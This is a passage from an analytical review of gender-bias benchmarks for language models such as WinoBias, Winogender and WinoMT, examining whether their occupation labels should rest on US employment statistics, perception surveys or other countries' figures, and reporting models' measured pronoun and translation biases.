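| Mechanic | 4 | 20 |

WinoBias uses employment shares as a substitute for stereotypes, which works if people's beliefs put each occupation on the same side of 50% as the employment figures do. The students' beliefs did so for eight of the ten occupations. They put writers at exactly 50% and tailors far on the male side, whereas WinoBias labels tailors as female. The US category for tailors also includes dressmakers and sewers, whom the students probably didn't have in mind.

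In the United States, beliefs about occupations also seem to lean towards men overall. Across the 106 occupations that Chen, Zhan and colleagues used, the median share of men was 56.5% in Kennison and Trofe's ratings and 47.3% in the employment figures. The average difference, calculated from their published results, was smaller, at about 5 points. The ratings are twenty years older than the employment figures, so part of the difference may reflect changes in the workforce.

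Perceived gender shares are good labels for a test of stereotypes but poor targets for a model's output. A model that matched the British estimates would portray one in five mechanics as women and two in three tailors as men, only because the students believed those were the shares.

### Whether models follow beliefs or statistics

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, chose their occupations from surveys of perceptions because they expected the text that models learn from to follow people's beliefs more closely than it follows official statistics. They wrote 15 sentence patterns, each with a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female occupation. In one, a doctor phones a nurse because "she" is late for the morning shift, and "she" could refer to either of them. Swapping the two workers and changing the pronoun gives four versions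 of each pattern, or 60 sentences. They tested each sentence three times on each of four unnamed models from 2023.

The four versions separate the effect of gender from other reasons for a model's choice. A model might always pick the first worker, or might rate a nurse as more likely than a doctor to get a call about being late. In either case, replacing "she" with "he" would not change its answer.

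The pronoun strongly affected all four models' choices. On average, they were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". (The paper's abstract gives a range of three to six times.) If these ratios compare the two workers in a sentence, the models followed the stereotype in about 87% of their definite choices for "she" and 77% for "he".

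The models mentioned the ambiguity in only 5% of their first answers. Three of the four mostly acknowledged it when asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person. When the researchers added names, as in "Mary, the doctor" and "John, the nurse", the models matched the pronoun to the name at least 97% of the time, even when the match went against the stereotype.

Kotek and colleagues compared the models' choices with Kennison and Trofe's ratings and with BLS figures. For "he", Kendall's tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the employment figures. For "she", it was 0.49 and 0.46. They conclude that the models' choices match people's beliefs more closely than employment statistics. The difference for "he" is suggestive, but the difference of 0.03 for "she", across 30 occupations, could easily be due to chance. The selection of occupations may also have favoured the ratings,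 because the researchers looked for jobs that people perceive as clearly male or female.

They also report that the models amplified stereotypes about women beyond both the ratings and the employment figures, but found no similar effect for men. This finding depends on how often one would expect a model to pick each worker for "she". Kotek and colleagues set that rate equal to the occupation's share of women, which is correct only if the two occupations' shares add up to 100%, as the physician and secretary example showed.

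#### A different answer from a different measure

*Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Bas, 2024) used the same 2003 ratings and found that models were closer to the statistics. The study compared five OpenAI models with 404 entries from the ratings, 316 occupations from the 2023 BLS figures, and a 50% line. Each prompt described someone at work, such as an accountant who keeps financial records, and required the model to answer "male" or "female". Bas used the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers.

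The measure was Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

D = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

P is the model's probability for each gender, Q is the reference point's, and the sum runs over both genders. Suppose a model gives "male" a probability of 90% for an occupation in which 70% of workers are men. Its divergence from the employment share is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12. Its divergence from an even split is about 0.37.

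All five models were closer to the BLS figures than to the ratings. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closest to the BLS figures, and GPT-4o was closest to both the ratings and an even split. (The statement in the paper's conclusion that GPT-4o also best matched the BLS figures contradicts the paper's results.) GPT-4o was still 1.9 times as far from an even split as from the BLS figures, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 4.2 times as far.

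This doesn't show that the models had learned the employment figures. If a model is certain that a mechanic is male, its divergence from a reference point is −ln(q), where q is the reference point's share of men. With the figures in the table above, that is 0.04 for the employment share, 0.22 for the perceived share and 0.69 for an even split. A model that had learned only which gender was in the majority would produce the same order for every occupation whose perceived share lies between its employment share and 50%. Perceived shares often fall in that range, so a very confident model will tend to look closer to statistics than to beliefs. The two comparisons also used different lists of occupations, which could account for some of the gap.

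The results from Kotek and colleagues and from Bas can both be correct, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the occupations, while Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the size of the probabilities. For example, the story-writing models in Chen, Zhan and colleagues' study ranked occupations more like the ratings than like the employment figures, but their share of men was further from the ratings. It averaged 19 to 35 points below the ratings, compared with 14 to 29 points below the employment figures.

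All three studies depend on what 80 people thought in 2003 or earlier. Bas acknowledges that newer ratings could change the results.

### Which answers people object to least

Ko and colleagues surveyed 58 people who were fluent in English, 36 of them men. Twenty-five were experts with backgrounds in fields such as AI ethics and human-computer interaction. The survey used ten pairs of occupations, each with one mostly male and one mostly female job. Half the participants saw questions about a man and the other half about a woman, such as "What is a more suitable job for a female living in the United States?" The options might be "Carpenter", "Designer" and "Not Sure". Participants had to quickly pick the least objectionable answer for a chatbot to give.

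The researchers scored the answers in the same way as those of their models:

| Group | Balance (target 0) | Refusal (target 1) | Alignment (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 58 | 0.479 | 0.255 | 1.414 |
| 25 experts | 0.453 | 0.320 | 1.345 |
| 33 non-experts | 0.495 | 0.206 | 1.452 |

Ko and colleagues infer that people tend to prefer answers that avoid refusal and align with real-world statistics. They take this as support for using statistical alignment as a measure of bias.

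The sample is too small for much confidence in the details. Only 29 people answered each version, so the percentage who chose a given job has a margin of error of up to 18 points. The experts chose "Not Sure" more often (80 of 250 answers, compared with 68 of 330 for the non-experts), but four experts who chose it every time would be enough to produce that difference.

The question is a bigger problem, because it implies that one job suits a woman better than the other. Participants could answer "Not Sure" instead of choosing a job, but they had no way to say that both jobs were equally suitable. The instruction to answer quickly may also have encouraged people to rely on stereotypes. Each participant saw questions about only one gender, so nobody compared a balanced set of answers with one that matched the workforce.

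The alignment score doesn't show a preference for accurate statistics either. Suppose that participants knew only which job in each pair was mostly female, and followed that stereotype often enough to produce the observed balance score of 0.479. The researchers chose occupations from across the whole range of employment shares. If those shares were evenly spread (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%), the alignment score would be:

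0.479 × 0.25 / 0.0825 ≈ 1.45

Here 0.25 is the average distance of the shares from 50%, and 0.0825 is their variance. The result is very close to the observed 1.414, so people who preferred stereotypical answers and ignored the actual percentages could have produced almost the same score.

A better survey could show people two sets of answers, one that matches employment shares and one with an even split, and let them call both acceptable. The results could help developers by showing which outputs people tolerate or prefer, but they couldn't establish which outputs are unbiased or what a model ought to produce. People who share a stereotype are less likely to object to an answer that repeats it, so their approval is weak evidence that the answer is fair. When a test sentence has a correct answer, people's preferences are irrelevant to whether the model got it right.

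## How well US employment figures fit the benchmarks' occupations

Official employment figures rest on firmer evidence than opinion surveys, but they describe occupational categories, while the benchmarks use single words. To give "manager" or "attendant" a percentage in WinoBias, Zhao and colleagues had to match each word to a category. They don't say how they did this, so readers have to work it out from the percentages.

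### Matching job titles to categories

WinoBias lists accountants and auditors as 61% women each, and cleaners and housekeepers as 89% each. The figures match within each pair because the Bureau of Labor Statistics groups these occupations together. Its *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* for 2017 has a single category for "accountants and auditors", with 60.3% women, and another for "maids and housekeeping cleaners", with 88.0%. WinoBias therefore has at most 38 separate figures for its forty occupation words, and they can't be used to tell whether the share of women differs between accountants and auditors.

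The match for "cleaner" is uncertain because the table also has a category for "janitors and building cleaners", in which 35.2% of workers are women. Someone who cleans offices at night probably belongs in that category, and WinoBias labels "janitor" as male. If "cleaner" covered both categories, 56% of cleaners would be women, so the label would still be female but most of the imbalance would be gone.

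Several other words are vaguer still:

| Word | WinoBias (% women) | Possible categories in the 2017 table (% women) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief | 27 | Chief executives 28.0 |
| CEO | 39 | Chief executives 28.0; all management occupations 39.8 |
| Manager | 43 | All management occupations 39.8; management, business and financial operations 44.0; managers not listed elsewhere 35.8 |
| Supervisor | 44 | Supervisors of retail sales workers 43.4; of office workers 70.1; of construction workers 3.0 |
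| Guard | 22 | Security guards 24.3; all protective services 22.3; crossing guards 52.2 |
| Clerk | 72 | All office and administrative support 72.2; shipping clerks 31.3; payroll clerks 89.5 |
| Attendant | 76 | Flight attendants 72.9; parking attendants 16.7; all personal care and service occupations 76.1 |

The share of women given for "chief", 28%, seems to be the figure for chief executives. "CEO" means the same job, but its share is 39%, close to the figure for all management occupations. Both words are labelled male with either figure, but the difference matters when a researcher uses the share as a target or to measure amplification. In the earlier invented example, 25% of the model's CEOs were women, which is 14 points of amplification measured from 39% but 3 points measured from 28%.

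The two benchmarks also give different figures for managers, who are 43% women in WinoBias and 38.5% in Winogender. Winogender's figure is for 2015, but a difference of a year or two can't account for 4.5 points. Women's share of management occupations rose only from 39.8% in 2017 to 40.5% in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. More likely, the figures cover different categories. Winogender's is close to the figure for management occupations, while WinoBias's is closer to the figure for a broader group that also includes business and financial specialists, such as accountants. Women were 43.8% of that group in 2016, according to the Bureau. A model that made 40% of managers women would have slightly too many by Winogender's figure and slightly too few by WinoBias's.

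"Guard" most likely means a security guard, which fits the label, although crossing guards are 52.2% women. "Attendant" is the most doubtful match. The 2017 table gives shares for six kinds of attendant, who work on aircraft, at food counters, in dining rooms, in entertainment, in car parks and at service stations. None of these shares reaches WinoBias's 76%, and the closest figure is for a large group that also includes hairdressers and childcare workers. Together, the six kinds of attendant number about 1.07 million workers, 45% of them women. If "attendant" means all six, WinoBias should have labelled it male.

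### Which year the WinoBias figures come from

Zhao and colleagues cite the CPS for 2017, but many of their figures differ from the 2017 averages even where the category is clear. Of 24 CPS categories with a fairly obvious counterpart in WinoBias, such as lawyers and librarians, only six match the WinoBias figure after rounding. The average difference is about 1.5 percentage points. The largest differences are for bakers (65% in WinoBias, 60.1% in the CPS), librarians (84% and 79.5%) and sewers (80% and 75.9%).

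A likely reason is that "2017" is the year the researchers looked up the figures. Full-year averages come out only after the year ends, so the latest ones available during 2017 were for 2016. None of the 24 differences changes a label, but they matter more to researchers who use WinoBias's percentages as precise targets for a model.

### Sampling error and missing categories

The monthly CPS sample covers roughly 60,000 households. If these contain one worker each on average, each sampled worker represented about 2,500 of the 153 million people employed in 2017, and the 174,000 editors in the table would correspond to about 68 people in the sample.

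The 2017 figure for editors, 54.1% women, would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way even if the survey reached different people every month. The true margin is larger because the survey includes the same households for several months, and their answers in different months are not independent. WinoBias's figure is only 52%, so the survey data don't rule out that most editors were men.

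Salespeople are closer to 50%, but their label is more secure because the category is larger. There were 3.2 million retail salespersons, and the same calculation gives a margin of error of at least 0.8 points around their 48.2%. Size also helps to explain why the figures for bakers, librarians and sewers differ so much between WinoBias and the 2017 table. All three categories are small, so their figures can jump by several points from one year to the next.

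The Bureau of Labor Statistics prints a dash instead of a share for categories with fewer than 50,000 workers. In 2017 these included actors, economists and four more kinds of attendant. The dash avoids the problem in the British comparison described earlier, where Garnham and colleagues had to treat withheld numbers as zero. But a benchmark that needs a published share can't include these occupations unless its creators merge them with others.

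### Changes since 2017

The next table compares the 2017 averages with more recent figures. The recent figures for carpenters, lawyers and nurses are the 2025 averages given at the start, and the others are the 2023 shares that Ko and colleagues calculated. The 2017 figure for supervisors combines all the kinds of supervisor that have a published share.

| Occupation | WinoBias (% women) | 2017 average | Recent figure | Year |
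|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2025 |
| Lawyer | 35 | 37.4 | 42.9 | 2025 |
| Physician | 38 | 40.0 | 46 | 2023 |
| Supervisor | 44 | 39.0 | 39 | 2023 |
| Salesperson | 48 | 48.2 | 48 | 2023 |
| Writer | 63 | 60.9 | 54 | 2023 |
| Sewer or tailor | 80 | 75.9 | 81 | 2023 |
| Nurse | 90 | 89.9 | 87.3 | 2025 |
| Receptionist | 90 | 91.0 | 89 | 2023 |
| Secretary | 95 | 95.0 | 92 | 2023 |

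None of the ten labels has flipped. Comparisons over time can easily mislead, however. For example, comparing WinoBias with the 2023 figures suggests that women's share of supervisors fell by five points, but the combined 2017 figure was already 39%. WinoBias probably used the figure for retail supervisors.

Physicians are the most likely of the ten occupations to change label soon. Women's share rose by about a percentage point a year between 2017 and 2023, and at that rate it would reach 50% in 2027. Part of the rise may come from a change in the official categories, since the 2017 table combines physicians and surgeons while the 2025 averages list surgeons separately, at 25.9% women. The effect is probably small, because if surgeons made up 5% of the combined group, removing them would have raised the 2017 share only from 40.0% to 40.7%.

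The seven-point fall for writers is harder to interpret because some of it could be chance. The sample includes few writers, and the method used for editors gives a margin of error of at least four points for a difference between two years.

The government shutdown prevented data collection in October 2025, so the 2025 averages cover eleven months, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years. The effect on an occupation's share of women is probably tiny. If the October share had differed from the average of the other months by 6 percentage points, including it would have changed the annual figure by only half a point. Losing a twelfth of the interviews also widens the margin of error by about 4%.

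### Work and people outside the figures

The CPS leaves out housework, which affects words for work that people also do at home. Women were 39.3% of the 2.1 million employed cooks in 2017, so WinoBias labels "cook" as male, but that figure does not include someone who cooks every day for a family. Adding only about 445,000 women and no men would bring the share to 50%. Whether home cooks belong in the figure depends on what "the cook" means in a sentence. WinoBias uses the words to refer to occupations, which favours the official figure, but a language model also learns the word from recipes and family stories.

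US employment figures should in principle include informal paid work, but people may not tell a government interviewer about cash jobs. If women and men in an occupation leave these jobs out equally often, the share of women doesn't change. If housekeepers paid in cash are mostly women and rarely report the work, the official share of women is too low, but housekeeping would still be labelled a mostly female occupation because that share is already 88.0%.

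The employment figures also leave out second jobs. The CPS counts a teacher who writes novels at night as a teacher, so its figure for writers describes people who spend most of their working hours writing.

The CPS table gives the percentage of women in each occupation, and readers have to assume that everyone else is a man. Rudinger and colleagues acknowledge that their two or three gender categories reflect the limits of such data. Their benchmark includes sentences with "they", but there is no employment share to compare the results with. The results can still be judged on accuracy, and the 2018 systems did badly. "They" should refer to the worker in half the sentences, but the rule-based system linked it to the worker in 1% of them and the neural system in 36%. The statistical system did so in 50%, but not necessarily in the right sentences. Rudinger and colleagues note that the systems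 often linked "they" to neither person, possibly because the word can also be plural.

The two-value coding has little effect on the employment shares. If 1% of an occupation's workers are neither women nor men, recording them as one or the other can change the share of women by at most one percentage point. The bigger problem is that a benchmark built on these shares cannot measure how a model treats those workers.

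### Whether a majority is a stereotype

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection, which better employment figures wouldn't answer. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, they examined four bias benchmarks, including WinoBias and Winogender, and found that the benchmarks often don't state clearly what they measure. Blodgett and colleagues ask which stereotype each test item is supposed to capture, and whether a majority in employment is a stereotype at all.

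The majority gender in an occupation can differ from the one people associate with it, as it does for tailors, and physicians may soon be a clearer case. If women become more than half of physicians, a benchmark that applies WinoBias's rule to new figures will relabel the occupation as female. Wrongly linking "he" to the physician would then count as an anti-stereotypical error, even if most people still pictured a man. Researchers who want to test for stereotypes should therefore check the labels against perceived shares, and could drop the occupations where the two disagree.

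The objection also applies to single items. Suppose a system wrongly links "she" to the receptionist when the carpenter is the right answer. It may have learned that carpenters are men, that receptionists are women, or both. WinoBias can't separate these possibilities because each of its sentences pairs a male occupation with a female one. Winogender separates them better because the second person in its sentences usually has no strong link to either gender. Neither benchmark measures the harm the association does, which also depends on how people use the system.

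### Pronouns and grammatical case

*WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) criticises Winogender's sentences more than its statistics. One objection is that the benchmark conflates lexical gender (that of a word such as "she") with social gender (that of a person). Correlating a system's treatment of "she" with employment shares assumes that the two match. They do for most workers, but some people use "they" or a newer pronoun such as "xe".

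The other objection is that Winogender treats "he", "him" and "his" as interchangeable but uses them unequally. Of its 120 templates, 89 have the subject form ("he" or "she"), 27 the possessive ("his" or "her") and only 4 the object form ("him" or "her"). If one occupation's sentences use "she" and another's use "her", part of the difference between their scores may come from grammatical case. Comparisons with "they" have a similar problem, because 17% of the templates need another change, such as "was" to "were".

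Gautam and colleagues wrote a new set, WinoPron, with 360 templates divided equally among subject, object and possessive pronouns. Each template has four versions, with forms of "he", "she", "they" and "xe". The object form was hardest for every model they tested. FLAN-T5-xxl, the largest, was 96.3% accurate on subject forms, 90.0% on possessives and 78.6% on object forms. The researchers suggest this is partly because "him" appears about half as often as "he" or "his" in large training collections.

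All nine models scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by an average of 10 points of F1. WinoPron adds many object forms and a rare pronoun, which would make it harder even if every Winogender sentence had been flawless, so the drop doesn't measure how wrong the Winogender scores were.

Gautam and colleagues measure bias without employment figures. In one example, a counsellor informs a patient about either "his qualifications" or "his insurance". A model that correctly identifies whom "his" refers to in both sentences can evidently do the task. If it then picks the patient in both sentences when "his" becomes "her", they infer a negative bias between "her" and "counsellor". If it picks the counsellor both times, they infer a positive bias.

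This method uses the model's own success with another pronoun as the reference point, which separates bias from a general inability to read the sentence. Tests on two versions of the SpanBERT model showed that bias can differ even between forms of the same pronoun, such as "him" and "his". A researcher would still need labels from employment figures or a survey to tell whether a bias follows a stereotype.

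### Comparing the mix of occupations

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses BLS data to check whether WinoBias contains the same mix of jobs as the US workforce, without considering the percentage of women in each job. Each of the forty occupations makes up 2.5% of WinoBias. In the paper's workforce figures for the same occupations, teachers are 6.9% of workers, nurses 5.17% and tailors less than 1%.

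They measure the mismatch with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Bas used to compare models with reference points, and get 0.1603. The number is hard to interpret by itself, but with natural logarithms it is about the divergence of an equal mix of occupations from a workforce in which half of the occupations each have three times as many workers as each of the others.

Zhang and colleagues call this a significant "representativeness bias", but they recognise that the equal numbers are deliberate. If nurses appeared in twice as many sentences as other workers, a model's treatment of nurses would count double. Equal numbers suit a test of whether a model relies on gender across many jobs, but are less suitable for estimating how often it would make a mistake about an actual worker. For that estimate, a researcher could weight each occupation's result by its number of workers.

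The exact value deserves some caution. Managers, salespeople, cashiers and nurses all have a share of exactly 5.17%, which suggests that the underlying counts were heavily rounded. The 2017 CPS table lists 3.2 million registered nurses and 17.8 million people in management occupations, so the result also depends on what "manager" means.

### What a failed test can still show

The papers introducing both benchmarks anticipated part of this criticism. Rudinger and colleagues describe Winogender as having high positive predictive value and low negative predictive value, meaning that a bad score is good evidence of gender bias, but a good score is weak evidence that there is none. Zhao and colleagues say much the same about WinoBias.

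This is a fair answer to complaints about what the benchmarks leave out, since missing occupations, missing pronouns and the focus on one country all give a biased system more ways to pass. It is a weaker answer to complaints about the sentences, because a system could misread an awkward or ambiguous one for reasons unrelated to gender. WinoBias partly guards against that by using each sentence with both pronouns and comparing averages over hundreds of sentences.

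Wrong labels are less of a threat to a failing result than they may seem. Suppose that a fraction e of the sentences have the wrong label, and that gender affects a system equally strongly in all of them. The wrongly labelled sentences then pull the gap in the opposite direction:

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If one sentence in ten had the wrong label, the average gap of 21.1 points in the 2018 results would correspond to a true gap of about 26 points, so label errors of this kind make a biased system look less biased than it is.

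## Using US figures for other countries and languages

Some occupations are mostly male in one country and mostly female in another, so a WinoBias label that is right for the US workforce can be wrong elsewhere. Researchers have nevertheless used the US labels in tests for at least ten other languages.

### Where the majority gender changes

Touileb and colleagues drew up separate lists of occupations from the official statistics of four countries, with 235 occupations for France, 415 for Norway, 325 for the United Kingdom and 314 for the United States. They count an occupation as balanced if 45% to 55% of its workers are women. By that standard, doctors are balanced in France and Norway, and lawyers are balanced in Norway. WinoBias labels both occupations as male, because women make up 38% of physicians and 35% of lawyers in its figures.

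For two occupations, the majority gender in Sweden is the opposite of the WinoBias label. *The Swedish Winogender Dataset* (Hansson, Mavromatakis and colleagues, 2021) lists women's share of 43 occupations according to Statistics Sweden, the national statistics office. Women are 54.4% of physicians, labelled male in WinoBias, and 31.3% of bakers, labelled female. The contrast is even larger for painters, who are 5.7% women in the United States and 57.0% in Russia, according to *Type B Reflexivization as an Unambiguous Testbed for Multilingual Multi-Task Gender Bias* (González, Barrett and colleagues, 2020).

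| Occupation | US (% women) | Other countries (% women) | Would the US label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 38 | Sweden 54.4; France and Norway 45 to 55 | Yes in Sweden, perhaps in France and Norway |
| Lawyer | 35 | Sweden 38.7; Norway 45 to 55 | Perhaps in Norway |
| Baker | 65 | Sweden 31.3 | Yes |
| Painter | 5.7 | Sweden 9.2; Russia 57.0 | Yes in Russia |
| Nurse | 90 | Sweden 90.5 | No |
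| Carpenter | 2 | France and UK under 2 | No |

The figures come from different years. The US figure for painters is from 2015, and the other US figures, taken from WinoBias, are probably from 2016. Touileb and colleagues downloaded theirs in October 2022, González and colleagues published theirs in 2020, and Hansson and colleagues don't give a year. The difference in years matters most for physicians. Women were 46% of US physicians by 2023, which would also count as balanced, so part of the contrast with France and Norway may only reflect the age of the WinoBias figures.

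Job categories don't always match across countries either. The US figure for painters almost certainly describes people who paint buildings, so comparing it with the Russian figure would be misleading if the latter included artists. The mismatch is clearer for pathologists. González and colleagues give 97.5% women for the United States and 60% for Denmark, but the US figure probably describes speech-language pathologists, who treat speech disorders. Touileb and colleagues list that job among those with the highest shares of women in the United States. A Danish pathologist is more likely to be a doctor who examines tissue.

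Figures from outside Europe and the United States are scarce in this research. González and colleagues found reliable shares for 51 of their 60 occupations in Denmark, 50 in Sweden and 38 in Russia, but only 10 in China, where the source was the 2000 census. They filled gaps with whatever was available, such as graduation statistics for Danish paramedics and a medical association's membership figures for Swedish doctors.

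They also found that employment shares correlate strongly across countries, so most labels should also hold outside the US. The Swedish list contains fairly obvious counterparts for 14 WinoBias occupations, and 12 of them keep their label under the Swedish figures. Each WinoBias sentence pairs an occupation labelled male with one labelled female, and "she" still points towards the latter as long as it has the larger share of women. The 14 occupations form 48 such pairs, and in 45 of them the occupation labelled female also has the larger share of women in Sweden. The exceptions are the baker paired with the physician, the lawyer or the salesperson.

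If gender affected a system equally strongly in all 48 pairs, the three reversed pairs would make the measured gap about an eighth smaller than the true one. US labels would therefore still detect strong bias in Swedish, though they would be misleading about bakers. The error might be larger for a country whose workforce is less similar to that of the United States.

### What the wrong country does to a verdict

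US figures do the most damage when a researcher uses them as targets. Suppose a Russian-language model portrays 57% of painters as women, in line with the Russian figure. Against the US figure of 5.7%, its statistical gap is 51 percentage points, so an accurate model looks badly biased. A model that portrays 5.7% of Russian painters as women would have a gap of zero, although that is a tenth of the actual share.

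Labels do less harm, because a system that resolves every pronoun correctly passes whichever country the labels come from. But they can hide a local stereotype. Suppose a Swedish system assumes that bakers are men and wrongly links "she" to a lawyer when the baker is the right answer. US labels class this sentence as pro-stereotypical, so the mistake lowers the pro-stereotypical score, which narrows the gap and makes the system look less biased.

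A benchmark also can't test a stereotype about an occupation it leaves out. According to Touileb and colleagues, photography is a gender-balanced occupation in the United States. A benchmark limited to occupations with a large majority of one gender in the US would therefore exclude photographers, even if it were used for a country where nearly all photographers are men.

### WinoMT and machine translation

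The US labels spread to other languages mainly through research on machine translation. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) combined the Winogender and WinoBias sentences into WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences, and used it to test translation into eight languages in which nouns for people usually show gender.

In one example, a doctor asks a nurse to help "her" with a procedure. The doctor is a woman, so the correct Spanish translation is "la doctora", and "el doctor" is an error. To detect such errors automatically, a program matches the English word for the worker with its translation, then reads the gender from the article or the word's ending. Native speakers agreed with the program in 87% of the cases they checked and with each other in 90%.

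Stanovsky and colleagues report three scores. Accuracy is the percentage of translations that keep the worker's gender. The other two are differences in F1, one between male and female workers and one between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. These are the results for Google Translate in 2019:

| Target language | Accuracy (%) | Male minus female | Pro minus anti |
|---|---|---|---|
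| Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 11.4 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 43.6 | 10.8 |
| Hebrew | 53.7 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 43.7 | 16.1 |
| German | 59.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Only the last column depends on US employment figures, because it uses the WinoBias labels. The 720 sentences from Winogender have no such labels, and *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) counts them as neutral. Someone who rejects US labels for Arabic or Russian can still use the first two columns, which show that Google Translate often got the gender wrong and did worse for women.

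The differences for Russian and Ukrainian in the last column may be small because US labels fit Russia and Ukraine poorly, or because the systems overuse masculine forms in general. A system that always used masculine forms would score the same on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, since half of each group is about men. Both languages have large gaps in score between male and female workers, so a general preference for masculine forms could have hidden much of the stereotyping. Swapping in local labels would show how much of the difference comes from the labels.

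Later work kept WinoMT's English sentences. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) extended WinoMT to Czech and Polish, which required new programs to identify the gender of a translated word. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) notes that large negative differences are as undesirable as large positive ones. Its standard is therefore still accuracy parity, and its labels are still based on US labour statistics.

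### Job titles with a grammatical gender

WinoMT relies on gendered nouns, but some nouns don't show the person's gender. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that the Spanish "sastre" (tailor) and the French "soldat" (soldier) have no feminine form, so the noun can't show that the person is a woman. French uses "garde" for guards of either gender. In Hebrew, the words for a male and a female baker are spelled the same unless the writer adds vowel marks. French and Italian also shorten the article to "l'" before a vowel, which hides its gender. A low score can therefore be partly due to such words rather than to a stereotype.

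Tests written directly in a gendered language have a different problem, which is that the job title can reveal the person's gender. If a French sentence calls a nurse "infirmière", the ending shows that she is a woman, and a model that continues with "elle" is following grammar. Using the masculine form for everyone doesn't solve this, because readers tend to picture a man, as *Mind the Gap* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter) notes about German. Touileb and colleagues found only masculine forms in the official lists and had to write the feminine ones themselves.

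A model may not treat the masculine and feminine forms of a job title as the same job. Kononykhina and colleagues gave five embedding models 39 pairs of German job titles, such as "Autor" and "Autorin" (male and female author). For each title, they retrieved the five closest of the 1,286 categories in the German occupational classification. Depending on the model and the reference text, the two lists differed by at least one category in 54% to 82% of pairs. This is a strict test of consistency, but some differences were large. The categories for "Autor" included composer, while those for "Autorin" included notary.

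This could affect the employment figures too. Statistics offices sort people's descriptions of their work into categories. If an office used such a model without checking its choices, women and men with the same job could end up in different categories, which would change the official share of women in both categories.

### Tests with Swedish, Danish and Norwegian figures

Hansson and colleagues modelled their 624 Swedish sentences on Winogender but replaced the US employment figures with Swedish ones. Some occupations didn't translate well because of differences between the two societies, so they chose others. They also had to combine categories, and their figure for "teacher" covers everyone from preschool teachers to driving instructors, occupations that may have very different shares of women.

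Swedish grammar required further changes. If a worker discusses her own progress, Swedish uses a possessive that doesn't show gender ("sina"), while "hennes" (her) means the progress is someone else's. The choice of word can therefore reveal the answer, which makes many of Winogender's possessive sentences unsuitable. For "they", Hansson and colleagues used "hen", a gender-neutral pronoun that the Swedish Academy added to its glossary only in 2015. They warn that systems trained on older texts may handle it badly. *SweWinogender 2.0* (Bouma, 2023) later recast the test as natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another.

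Local employment figures don't remove the difference between the workforce and written text. Hansson and colleagues estimated Swedish text shares from 57 million sentences of news, social media and scientific prose, by checking whether "she" or "he" occurred in the same sentence as the occupation. By this measure, physicians were 34.3% female and teachers 29.0%, compared with 54.4% and 77.0% in employment. Part of the difference arises because the texts contain more male than female words overall. If q is the female fraction of all gendered sentences and x the employment share as a fraction, the text share expected from this general imbalance alone is:

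y = qx / (qx + (1 − q)(1 − x))

For example, if q were 0.3, the formula would predict 34% for physicians, almost exactly the observed figure. For teachers it would predict 59%, about twice the observed figure, so something more specific must affect how these texts mention teachers.

#### Grammar as the reference point

González and colleagues used the same feature of Swedish grammar to build a test in which answers can be marked wrong without employment figures. The test covers Danish, Swedish, Russian and Chinese. In Danish, "Lægen lagde bogen på hendes bord" means that the doctor put the book on her table, where "her" must refer to someone other than the doctor. A system that interprets the table as the doctor's has made a grammatical error, whatever the share of women among Danish doctors.

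The benchmark combines 38 sentence patterns with two tenses and the 60 occupations from Caliskan and colleagues' study, giving 4,560 basic sentences per language. One task was to translate from English, where "his wallet" and "her wallet" can both mean the worker's own. For Danish, the system used the form meaning "own" for 93.7% of masculine pronouns and 72.9% of feminine ones. The figures were 90.0% and 73.1% for Swedish, and 69.3% and 18.1% for Russian. Most Russian translations of "her" therefore meant that the item belonged to someone other than the worker, a bias that can be seen without labour statistics.

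The researchers then correlated the models' extra errors on feminine pronouns with employment shares, to see whether national figures explained them better than US figures did. They name four cases where the national figures did better:

| Task and language | Correlation with national figures | Correlation with US figures |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, Danish | −0.35 | −0.28 |
| Inference, Swedish | −0.36 | −0.34 |
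| Translation, Russian | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Translation, Swedish | −0.31 | −0.14 |

This is weak evidence that models pick up local patterns. The difference for Swedish inference is negligible, and the paper gives no significance test for any of the four. It also doesn't report an advantage for national figures in Danish translation or Russian inference. On a fill-in-the-blank task, national figures did better on average, but the difference wasn't significant. For coreference resolution, ten Chinese occupations were too few to distinguish between the two sets of figures.

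#### A Norwegian benchmark

*NorBench* (Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of tests for Norwegian language models. Most of the tests measure ordinary skills such as answering questions, but one part applies Touileb and colleagues' normative and descriptive scores to occupations, using figures from the Norwegian statistics office. A model that treats lawyers as gender-balanced gains on both scores, because the profession is balanced in Norway. With the WinoBias figure of 35%, the same behaviour would count as a descriptive error.

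Norwegian is easy to match to one country's statistics because almost all its speakers live in Norway. Even so, a Norwegian model's score can't be compared directly with a French model's. Touileb and colleagues warn that the national lists contain different occupations, and they recommend comparing models within a country.

### Two workforces for one translation

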